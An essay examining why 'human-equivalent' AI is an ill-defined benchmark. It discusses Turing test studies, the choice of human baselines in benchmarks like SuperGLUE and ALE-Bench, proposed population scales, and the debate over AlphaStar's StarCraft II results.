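# Why "human-equivalent" intelligence is an ill-defined benchmark

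## What "human-equivalent" claims about a machine

To say that a machine has human-equivalent, or human-level, intelligence is to claim that it is as intelligent as people are. Some researchers have treated such intelligence as the main goal of artificial intelligence since the 1950s, forecasters predict when machines will reach it, and company heads occasionally announce that their systems have nearly reached or passed it. There is no agreed procedure for measuring it, although the term sounds like the result of a measurement, and two people who both accept that a machine is "human-equivalent" may believe quite different things about what it can do.

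Like "M is faster," the claim "machine M is human-equivalent" is incomplete. A hearer cannot judge it until the speaker supplies five missing details.

1. Which people M matches. As Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out, the usual definitions leave open whether "human" means the best person at a task, someone picked at random or an average over everybody.
2. Which tasks. Researchers usually answer with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which they can give to one system after another.
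3. Under what conditions M and the people work: how long they have, what tools and instructions they get, how much they may practise beforehand.
4. By what statistic the speaker compares them. It may be an average score, a share of games won or a rank among players. Most comparisons need a human baseline, the score that a sample of people obtained on the same test.
5. What the speaker infers from the result. "M scored as well as these people on this test" is a report. "M is as intelligent as people" goes well beyond it, and the step depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure.

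The last blank is hard to fill even for modest claims. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem as external validity in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Their example is that researchers still argue over whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure any understanding of language.

Changing only the baseline can reverse a verdict on whether a machine is human-equivalent. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test in which a person chatted with one unseen partner and then decided whether that partner was human. With the best instructions the researchers tried, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, passed for human in 49.7% of games. That is about the rate expected by chance, so one could fairly report that judges were guessing. But real people passed in 66% of games, and Jones and Bergen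 concluded that GPT-4 fell well short of that human baseline. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar five-minute test in which GPT-4 passed 54% of the time. Its title is based on the comparison with chance, although real people again passed more often than GPT-4. GPT-4's score had risen by about four points, and most of the difference between the two papers' conclusions comes from the baseline each used.

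### The imitation game

Both experiments descend from a proposal by the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" He declined to settle the meaning of "think" by looking at how people use it, since that would turn the question into an opinion poll. To avoid the undefined word, he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

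Turing's imitation game specifies much of the comparison. The tasks are whatever one can type about. The conditions rule out looks and voice because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The statistic is the interrogator's error rate when a man and a woman play the game, which need not be 50%. Turing was less precise about the people. He wrote of "an average interrogator" without saying which population the average should come from, and by the end of his fifth section he had replaced the machine's female rival with a man.

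Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose the imitation game because its thinking is very unlike a person's. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. On his account, therefore, losing the game would show little about whether a machine can think, though passing would be good evidence that it can.

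For decades, no machine passed the Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed report of a 2025 experiment that followed Turing's design more closely than the one-partner tests had. Each interrogator typed to two "witnesses" at once on a split screen, one a person and one a machine, and had at most five minutes before saying which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

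The three-party design removes the ambiguity in GPT-4's result. Whenever an interrogator judges the machine to be the human, the real person loses, so the two win rates add up to 100%. Chance and the human baseline are therefore both 50%.

The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that runs on hand-written rules. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played under two sets of instructions. One told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some useful facts, such as recent news. The other added a persona: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. Without it the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Split by where the participants came from, the shares of games in which interrogators chose the machine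 look like this:

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

The researchers repeated the five-minute test with 205 Prolific participants, who had to talk for a full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

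Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Without a persona, both models passed with the Prolific workers and failed with the students, so changing the participants reversed the verdict for the same models. (The instructions differed slightly between the groups, to give each model facts that its human competitors would know.) The students may have had an advantage because they had common ground to ask about, such as campus lunch spots. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics.

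The rule also makes it easier to pass with fewer games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of only 76 games. The same win rate over four times as many games would have been significantly below half, and therefore a failure. The researchers recognised that it is difficult to prove an absence of difference, so they used ELIZA as a check. Interrogators did spot ELIZA, which shows that the test can detect at least a wide gap. The small sample does not undermine the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona, whose win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

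### Why a pass did not settle the question

A machine has passed a fair version of the test Turing proposed, by a clear margin. Few people concluded that it was as intelligent as a person, and the reason is clear from the transcripts. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in about 12%. When they justified their verdicts, they mentioned linguistic style more than anything else. One of the most reliable signs that a witness was human was that it did not know something. The witness in Turing's own sample dialogue is similarly fallible. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for half a minute and gives a total that is wrong by a hundred. Whether the error was deliberate or a misprint, copying such errors could help a machine pass.

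ELIZA's result is the hardest to reconcile with reading the win rate as a scale of intelligence. It did as well as GPT-4o, with an overall win rate of 23% against 21%, even though GPT-4o can write working computer programs and ELIZA rearranges its partner's sentences according to a script. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI system.

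Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human more often than they chose the real person. If the test measured likeness to humans directly, the best possible score would be 50%. Jones and Bergen explain the higher score by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI system, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than many real participants did. They add that the participants might have matched GPT-4.5's score if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

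They defend the result against the charge that it depended on tricks. They argue that every machine needs some instructions, and that without any, a language model would admit to being one. Each game also sets the machine against a real person, so it has to seem more human than half of those people, which slang and typing errors alone would be unlikely to achieve. This defense seems right, but it supports only the claim that the models imitate people well in short conversations, not the claim about intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The experiment carefully fills in the first four blanks above, and the argument is now about the fifth.

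### From computing power to AGI

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of "human equivalence", a term Turing did not use, in his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and thought that hardware and software together might close it within about a decade. Others could check and repeat only the hardware part of his argument.

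Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the processing power and memory a machine would need to match the brain. His calculation, set out in a book of the same year (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS.

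The only task in this calculation is detecting edges and movements. Moravec accounts for everything else a brain does by scaling up by a ratio of sizes, and the result depends on the ratio he chooses. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate in which he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. A computer of the right size also can't do anything without a program. Moravec's answer was that AI programs tend to perform better as researchers get faster machines. In the published exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that where a field lacks knowledge rather than processing power, there is no particular reason for ability to keep pace with the hardware. "Human-equivalent" in Moravec's hardware sense therefore describes capacity, and a predicted date for it is an estimate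 of when a certain amount of computing might become affordable, not of what anyone will be able to do with it.

Later terms focused on ability again, but were less precise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to handle a wide range of tasks, and many writers, though not all, add that it must match people across that range. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that "AGI" has become a common name for the goal of human-level intelligence, so writers often use the two terms interchangeably. But their meanings can differ. One well-known research definition, which Fletcher and Vu Khan trace to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without reference to people. A search engine, meanwhile, has long been better than any single person at recalling facts, but nobody calls it AGI because it does only one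 thing.

The word "general" is also underspecified. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the ability to perform many tasks fixed in advance and the capacity to be trained for any task. A system could have the first without the second. Companies have their own definitions, some tied to economic value, and surveys of researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the effect an "illusion of consensus," in which people use the same word and assume they share a goal. They object to the shared word hiding disputes, but they do not think disputed terms are bad in themselves, and they cite privacy and fairness as ideas about which disagreement has been useful.

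People who want firmer evidence than conversation have used several kinds of human performance as yardsticks. Three that differ clearly are games, child development and creative work. Games are supposed to measure competitive skill, since the rules are fixed, the opponents are trying to win, and the result is a number that nobody has to interpret. Child development is supposed to show how learning proceeds, meaning which abilities come first and how much experience each one takes. Interest in it goes back to Turing, who suggested in the same paper that one might build a child's mind and educate it. Creative work is supposed to show originality, which means making something good without simply taking it from examples. The same person can do well on one of these yardsticks and badly on another. A chess grandmaster may be unable to draw, and a three-year-old who learns new words every day will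 lose to almost anyone at chess.

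## Which people the machine is compared with

People differ so much in almost every ability that a single score can put a machine above some of them and below others. A claim of human-level performance therefore needs a reference population, the group of people whose performance counts as "human". The usual candidates are the median adult, the trained professional, the best living person, a team, and humanity as a whole.

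### The candidates

The median adult is closest to what "human-level" suggests in ordinary speech. One definition collected by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues requires a machine to be "at least as intelligent as an average human" and uses a separate name, AI+, for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "Human level" then covers everyone from the average person to the most intelligent, which is a very wide band. The median is also a strange standard for specialised skills, because a machine that cannot read a chest X-ray or speak Finnish matches the median adult, who can do neither.

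Someone deciding whether to give a job to a machine will want to compare it with the people who do the job now, which is the case for using trained professionals as the reference group. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) builds most of its scale on this comparison. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The reference population therefore changes between "Emerging" and "Competent", from people without the skill to people with it. It also changes from task to task. Nearly every adult is skilled at recognising faces but very few are skilled at patent law, so the 50th percentile of skilled adults is an ordinary person for face recognition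 and a working lawyer for patent law.

Comparing a machine with the best living person avoids the need to sample people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, give the examples of IBM's Deep Blue, which played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Watson, which played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* If a machine reliably beats the champion, it hardly matters which other people it could have been compared with. But champions exist only where people already compete and keep rankings, and requiring a machine to beat the best person at every task would set a standard that no human has ever met.

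Teams do much of the world's difficult work, so a machine could also be compared with a team. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) go further and propose testing teams of people and AI systems. They write that researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. They would keep such tests but worry that relying on them steers developers toward replacing workers. Their proposal also complicates the choice of baseline. If professionals now work with AI tools, a baseline of unaided people no longer reflects how the job is done, but a baseline of aided people rises every time the tools improve.

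"All of humanity" can mean everyone's combined expertise or a person drawn at random from everyone alive. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) uses the first sense, defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms "collective human expertise". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the second. These standards are very different, because combined expertise includes everything that anybody knows, while a person drawn at random may be a small child.

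### Who has stood for "human" in practice

Researchers often test whoever is easy to reach. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations, and Romero and colleagues list some of the faults Wei's team documented: small samples, convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and scores with no estimate of uncertainty.

Declerck and colleagues show how much such faults can matter in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten English-language tasks. The best specialised systems of the time beat its human baseline on six of them. For six of the ten tasks, the benchmark's creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them a short training phase. Only workers who scored at or above the median in training did the main task. Five workers then answered each question and their majority vote counted as the human answer, so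 the human scores on these tasks are those of a group drawn from the better half of a pool of online workers.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each answer correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But on another SuperGLUE task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score is an average of individual scores. The people tested were not lexicographers and had no list of senses to consult.

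On almost all the tasks, people answered only part of the test that the systems took. In the cases Declerck and colleagues describe, that part was between 3% and 21%. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others. The answer key also contained mistakes. One passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but when the test asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, the key's answer is "true". A careful reader loses a point there, while a system trained on similar examples may have learned the habits of the people who wrote the key.

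Screening and majority votes raise the human score, while low pay and errors in the answer key lower it, so it is hard to tell whether the baseline was too high or too low. Declerck and colleagues therefore found no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, but added that nobody could claim the opposite either.

Researchers who compare a model with a professional group can still choose very different groups. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) uses a human baseline of 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, none of them yet licensed. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests language models on predicting the results of experiments, uses a group in which 74% hold doctorates and matches each person's field to the questions. A model that scored as well as either group could be described in a press release as "matching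 humans".

### One scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose a five-step procedure for replacing these assorted groups with a single reference, the world population, and describing a task's difficulty by how rare success at it would be.

1. They collect test questions for which they know what share of people answered correctly. Their sources include PISA and TIMSS, two international school assessments, and ICAR, a free reasoning test.
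2. A language model grades each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, following written rubrics. The scales include logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and "volume", which depends on how long a fully competent person would need.
3. A language model estimates p, the share of the world's population that would answer correctly under similar exam conditions.
4. The formula L = −log_B(p) turns that share into a difficulty level, L.
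5. They fit the base, B, separately for each scale by looking at how fast success falls from one rubric grade to the next.

The result depends mostly on the third step. In one PISA question, 15-year-olds had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that relates the length of his pace to his steps per minute, and 19% succeeded. The prompt gives the model this result and a description of the pupils, then asks it to estimate the success rate for everyone alive, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age and illness.

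The level in step 4 is the number of times one has to divide the population by B to be left with the people who succeed. Take a question that 1% of people can answer. If B is 10, dividing by 10 twice leaves 1%, so the question is at level 2. If B is 5, the level is log(100)/log(5), or about 2.9. If B is 32, it is about 1.3. (An older version of the formula, which also appears in the paper, adds half a level and would put the question at 2.5 for B = 10.)

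The original scales all assumed a base of 10, but Romero and colleagues estimate a base of about 5 for knowledge and about 32 for volume. By these estimates, about one person in 125 can reach level 3 on the knowledge scale and about one in 33,000 on the volume scale, so a machine at level 3 on both would be far more unusual, compared with people, in volume than in knowledge. Some of the estimates are shaky. For social cognition, questions graded at higher levels came out easier, which the researchers attribute to having too few examples.

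Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues could check only a smaller version of the third step. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate for the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 percentage points on TIMSS.

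For comparison, leaving the subgroup's rate unadjusted produces an average error of 0.068 on ICAR, which the models cut by roughly half. On TIMSS it produces an average error of 0.129. Three of the five models did worse there than no adjustment, and the other two did only slightly better.

The TIMSS results also depended on the country. In a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates correlated with the real success rates at about 0.59. In a cluster that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, or almost no relationship. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, and they expect better models to narrow the gap. For now, a scale meant to represent humanity works best for the rich English-speaking countries that already dominate many baselines.

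The models also disagree about the world as a whole. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' success rates by an average of 9 percentage points, and those from the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. A gap is not necessarily a mistake, because the world's population should perform differently from schoolchildren. But the estimates cannot all be right, and there are no measurements to choose between them. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) provides separate evidence that language models are unreliable stand-ins for people. It reports that agents playing the participants in published studies can miss or reverse the effects that real participants showed.

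Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world population includes babies and people in cognitive decline, which could make "human level" easier for a machine to reach. They reply that the population only fixes the unit, much as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator once fixed the metre, and that one can then place any narrower group on the same scale. This is a good answer to the complaint that the choice is arbitrary, but a weaker one to the complaint about guesswork, because surveyors could measure the Earth, whereas the world population's performance has to be estimated.

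### Adults who finished secondary school

Google DeepMind has proposed a comparison group that researchers could recruit. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want a broad sample, but they also want to know how a system will cope with real situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen through schooling. The people and the machine would get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. The machine would be scored by its percentile among the people on each of ten mental abilities.

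How much the education rule raises the standard depends on whom it leaves out. Suppose half of all adults finished secondary school, and all of them outscored everyone else on some test. A machine at the median of all adults would then be at the bottom of DeepMind's sample. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so the shift would be smaller, but it could still be considerable on anything schools teach. The rule also doesn't specify a country or language, although what people learn in secondary school varies a good deal from place to place.

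Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that scores above the sample's median on every ability from one that scores at the 99th percentile on every ability and so could match almost anyone in the sample. They consider a stricter bar, the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score also tends to rise with sample size, since the best of 10,000 people is likely to be better than the best of 100.

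A percentile becomes uninformative at the top for the same reason. A sample of 1,000 people contains about ten above the 99th percentile, too few to learn much from about abilities that one person in 10,000 has. Romero and colleagues' scale extends that far only because a model estimates the numbers. DeepMind's rule seems the better of the two for checking a claim, because anyone can ask who took the test and how they did.

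### The same rating with different results

A machine's rank among people can mislead even when everyone agrees on which people to compare it with. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition with around 1,000 participants at a time. Contestants write programs for problems such as delivery routing, where nobody knows the best possible solution and a better program earns a higher score. An entrant's rank in each contest determines a "performance" figure, typically between 0 and 3500, and a formula combines these figures into an overall rating.

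OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with four hours to refine its programs for each problem, earned a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of contestants. Its average performance was 1520, which is only in the top 22.3%. The difference comes from how it spread its good and bad results:

| | Performance of 1600 or more | Performance of 2400 or more |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high (rating 2104) | 32.5% of problems | 5.0% of problems |
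| People with ratings of 2050–2150 | 56.2% | 4.0% |

The model's best results were about as frequent as those of people with the same rating, since the gap between 5% and 4% is less than one problem out of 40. But it reached 1600 on only 13 of the 40 problems (32.5%), while people with the same rating would be expected to do so on about 22. By that measure it resembled people rated between 1600 and 1700, who reach 1600 on 33.9% of problems.

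AtCoder's rating rewards high scores without punishing low ones, to encourage contestants to take risks and to enter even when they don't expect to do well. This works for people, but it gives too high a rating to a machine that is excellent at a few kinds of problem and mediocre at the rest. Speed also helps the machine, since o4-mini-high could write more than 100 programs for a problem, a number that Imajuku and colleagues consider unrealistic for a person even in contests that last a week or two.

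The choice of statistic can even determine whether a model ranks above or below the average contestant. In a test without the long period of refinement, OpenAI's o3-high had a rating of 1456, slightly above the human average of 1414, but its average performance was 1044, well below the human average of 1260. Newer models may well rank higher than these two, but a rating that discounts bad results will still favour uneven systems.

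The people counted in these percentiles had all entered at least five contests, so they are probably far better at such problems than the median adult. The percentile that DeepMind's AlphaStar reached on the ladder of the video game StarCraft II likewise compares it only with people who play the game.

### Repairing the baseline

Researchers can still compare machines with people. Romero and colleagues explicitly keep humans as the reference and want a better way to make the comparison. Policymakers and the public have a good sense of what people can do, so they can learn something from a human comparison that they could not learn from a raw score.

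Much of the work of fixing these baselines is ordinary record-keeping. Declerck and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people they tested, how they recruited them, how much they paid them, and the participants' backgrounds, languages and expertise. They also recommend training participants properly and publishing each person's answers. Anyone could then recalculate the baseline as an average or a majority vote and see how far apart the best and worst participants were. A hospital, for example, could also compare the machine with nurses alone if the sample included enough of them.

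*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, turns similar advice into requirements. Developers have to state the number of participants, how they recruited them and any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the model. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and justify the reference point it uses instead. The main obstacle to human baselines is that, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, obtaining ethical approval, recruiting people and measuring their performance is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions.

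Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doubts that "human-level intelligence" can be repaired enough to define AGI. He objects that "human" is an ill-defined comparator because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. Researchers can largely meet this objection by naming the population they use. But Majumdar also argues that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense. They have adapted to a narrow range of surroundings, and they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Better sampling cannot answer this second objection, because a perfectly representative sample might show that a machine outscores 70% of adults on one test, but not that the machine or the adults could do equally well on a different one.

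## What AlphaStar's StarCraft results showed

In 2019 AlphaStar, the system that Google DeepMind built to play StarCraft II, earned a higher rating than 99.8% of the active players on the game's European server. Researchers seldom know a comparison group so exactly: it was about 90,000 people whom the server had rated in the same way. Hardly anyone disputed the choice of people, but there was argument about how fast AlphaStar could act, how much of the game it could see and how long it had practised. It played humans under three different sets of conditions in less than a year, and did better under some than others.

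### What the game demands

StarCraft II is a war game from Blizzard Entertainment in which two players usually face each other on a map that neither can see in full. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Players start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game.

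Enemy units stay hidden until a player's own units come close enough to see them, so players have to send scouts to learn what the other side is building. Players manage an economy and direct battles simultaneously, in real time. They also need to plan ahead, because a game typically lasts about ten minutes but can last an hour, and building extra workers early may bring no benefit until much later. No single strategy is best, because one kind of army may beat another and lose to a third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

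Players call managing the economy and the overall plan "macro" and controlling individual units in battle "micro". Micro rewards speed, and Blizzard designed the game for human speeds. Players pointed out that a big army of Stalkers, a Protoss unit, should normally lose to a big army of Immortals but can win if someone controls every Stalker precisely enough. A sufficiently fast player therefore has different strategies to choose from than other players do.

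### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar received a list of visible units and their properties rather than an image of the screen, and a neural network chose commands that went straight to the game without a mouse or keyboard. At each step, it had about 10^26 possible commands. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the final version learned.

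AlphaStar began by imitating people. The researchers took 971,000 recordings of games by players in the top 22% and trained the network to predict the player's next action. They then trained it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players.

After that, AlphaStar agents played one another in a league, and each adjusted its network to win more often. In a game like StarCraft, an agent that only plays its latest self can cycle through the same strategies, as if learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. The league therefore kept frozen copies of older agents as opponents, almost 900 of them by the end, and matched each agent mostly against those it struggled to beat. Under the main rule, the chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that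 opponent and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the hardest opponent in 71% of its games and the easiest in about 1%.

Only three of the twelve agents in training, one for each race, were candidates to play people. The other nine were "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in those three or in the league as a whole. The three main agents improved by learning to beat the exploiters.

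AlphaStar reached the human range by building on human games, which remained important throughout its training. Training penalised agents for straying from the behaviour they had learned by imitation and sometimes gave them extra reward for following human openings. In a smaller experiment on one map, an agent trained without human data scored 149 on an internal rating scale, below the 418 scored by the game's easiest built-in opponent. With all the human data, the score was 1,540.

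### Three sets of games

| | December 2018 | January 2019 | Ladder, 2019 (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | TLO, then MaNa | MaNa | Players who had agreed to take part |
| Result | Won 5–0 and 5–0 | Lost one game | Won 61 of 90 games |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | Catalyst LE | Catalyst LE | Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove, New Repugnancy |
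| Training | League of 14 days (about a week less against TLO) | 7 days | League of 44 days |
| View | Whole map, except what the game hides | One screen at a time | One screen at a time |
| Action limit | 600 a minute over any 5 seconds, 300 over a full minute | Apparently unchanged | 22 actions in any 5 seconds |

The December matches took place in secret. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, reports that each agent had played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. TLO (Dario Wünsch), a professional who normally played Zerg, was using his second-best race. MaNa (Grzegorz Komincz) specialised in Protoss and was among the ten strongest Protoss players, so his defeat is more impressive. A player would have only a 1 in 32 chance of beating an equal opponent 5–0.

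The format helped AlphaStar. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, reports that a different agent played each of the eleven games in December and January. Neither professional could learn an opponent's habits in one game and use that knowledge in the next. MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much his play depended on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

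When DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar. The earlier agents had seen every visible unit on the map at once, but this one had to move a camera around, as people do, and could see in detail only what was on its screen. MaNa won the game. By one viewer's account, he kept raiding AlphaStar's base from a flying transport, and AlphaStar chased the transport with three aircraft that cannot shoot at flying targets, although a single aircraft of another type would have stopped the raids.

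Korzekwa considers three explanations for the new agent's loss to MaNa: it may have struggled to handle the camera, it may have needed more training, or all the agents may have had exploitable flaws and MaNa had finally found one. He thinks the first two mattered most. The new agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and it had about as much training as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their practice games against the agents that played MaNa. He doesn't rule out the third explanation. DeepMind had rated the camera version at over 7,000 on its internal scale, above either professional, but that rating came mostly from games against other agents. An agent can beat every opponent in its league and still have a weakness that a person can find quickly. One game is also little evidence, since a player who wins 70% of the time still loses almost a third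 of their games.

The ladder games were the most careful test. On a ladder, players rise or fall in rank as they win or lose against opponents of similar strength. From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder against people who had agreed that they might face it but did not know when. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players recognized AlphaStar after 50 games, because three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period and the replays contained moves that looked difficult or impossible for a person. DeepMind then switched accounts regularly.

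AlphaStar's final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. That put all three agents in Grandmaster, a league for the top 200 players in a region. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

For comparison, Vinyals and colleagues calculated TLO's rating from his 200 most recent matches, as a check on their method, and got 6,334. Blizzard's formula puts a player's chance of winning at about Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By that formula, the Protoss agent would beat TLO in about 46% of games, the Terran agent in about 31% and the Zerg agent in about 19%. The agents' ratings are rough because each rests on 30 games, but the agents that reached Grandmaster under stricter conditions were probably weaker than TLO, whom an earlier version had beaten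 5–0 when he played his second-best race.

DeepMind said it had completed the StarCraft II challenge. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, said AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world champion level and was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. Both claims could be true, because DeepMind was comparing AlphaStar with ranked online players, while Churchill was comparing it with the world champion.

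### Clicks, decisions and precision

DeepMind argued in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals MaNa and TLO by making better decisions, not by clicking faster. It cited their average actions per minute, which were 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and AlphaStar's average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind added in a correction that TLO's average was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions (those that do something in the game) were sometimes faster than either player's.

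Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, went through the recordings to see what the players did at their busiest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute (180 against 270) and had a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). His software leaves some actions out, so these figures are not comparable with DeepMind's. But MaNa reached his peak early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which achieved little. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, with each command aimed at a particular unit. To show how little the raw count means, Korzekwa played two games himself and gave as many pointless commands as he could in one of them. His average rose from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

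Korzekwa then examined 15 games between fast professionals. Outside combat, they often reached 550 to 600 APM for five seconds. In combat, they usually peaked between 200 and 350, and he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached a combat peak of almost 500 even in its slowest win over MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds. It also never misclicked. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won. He admits that he is no expert at the game and that he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even with a fair amount of error.

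A former semi-professional player who had also coached the game disagreed, arguing that the skill lies in deciding quickly. MaNa's pointless flicking shows that a person can physically perform 600 actions per minute. Players slow down in battle because they have to work out what to do, and professionals differ from amateurs mainly in doing this in milliseconds rather than seconds. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts of actions show fast decisions, much as a chess program would easily beat a grandmaster at speed chess without moving the pieces any faster. He expected a machine with a mouse and human-like motor control to make largely the same "inhuman" moves.

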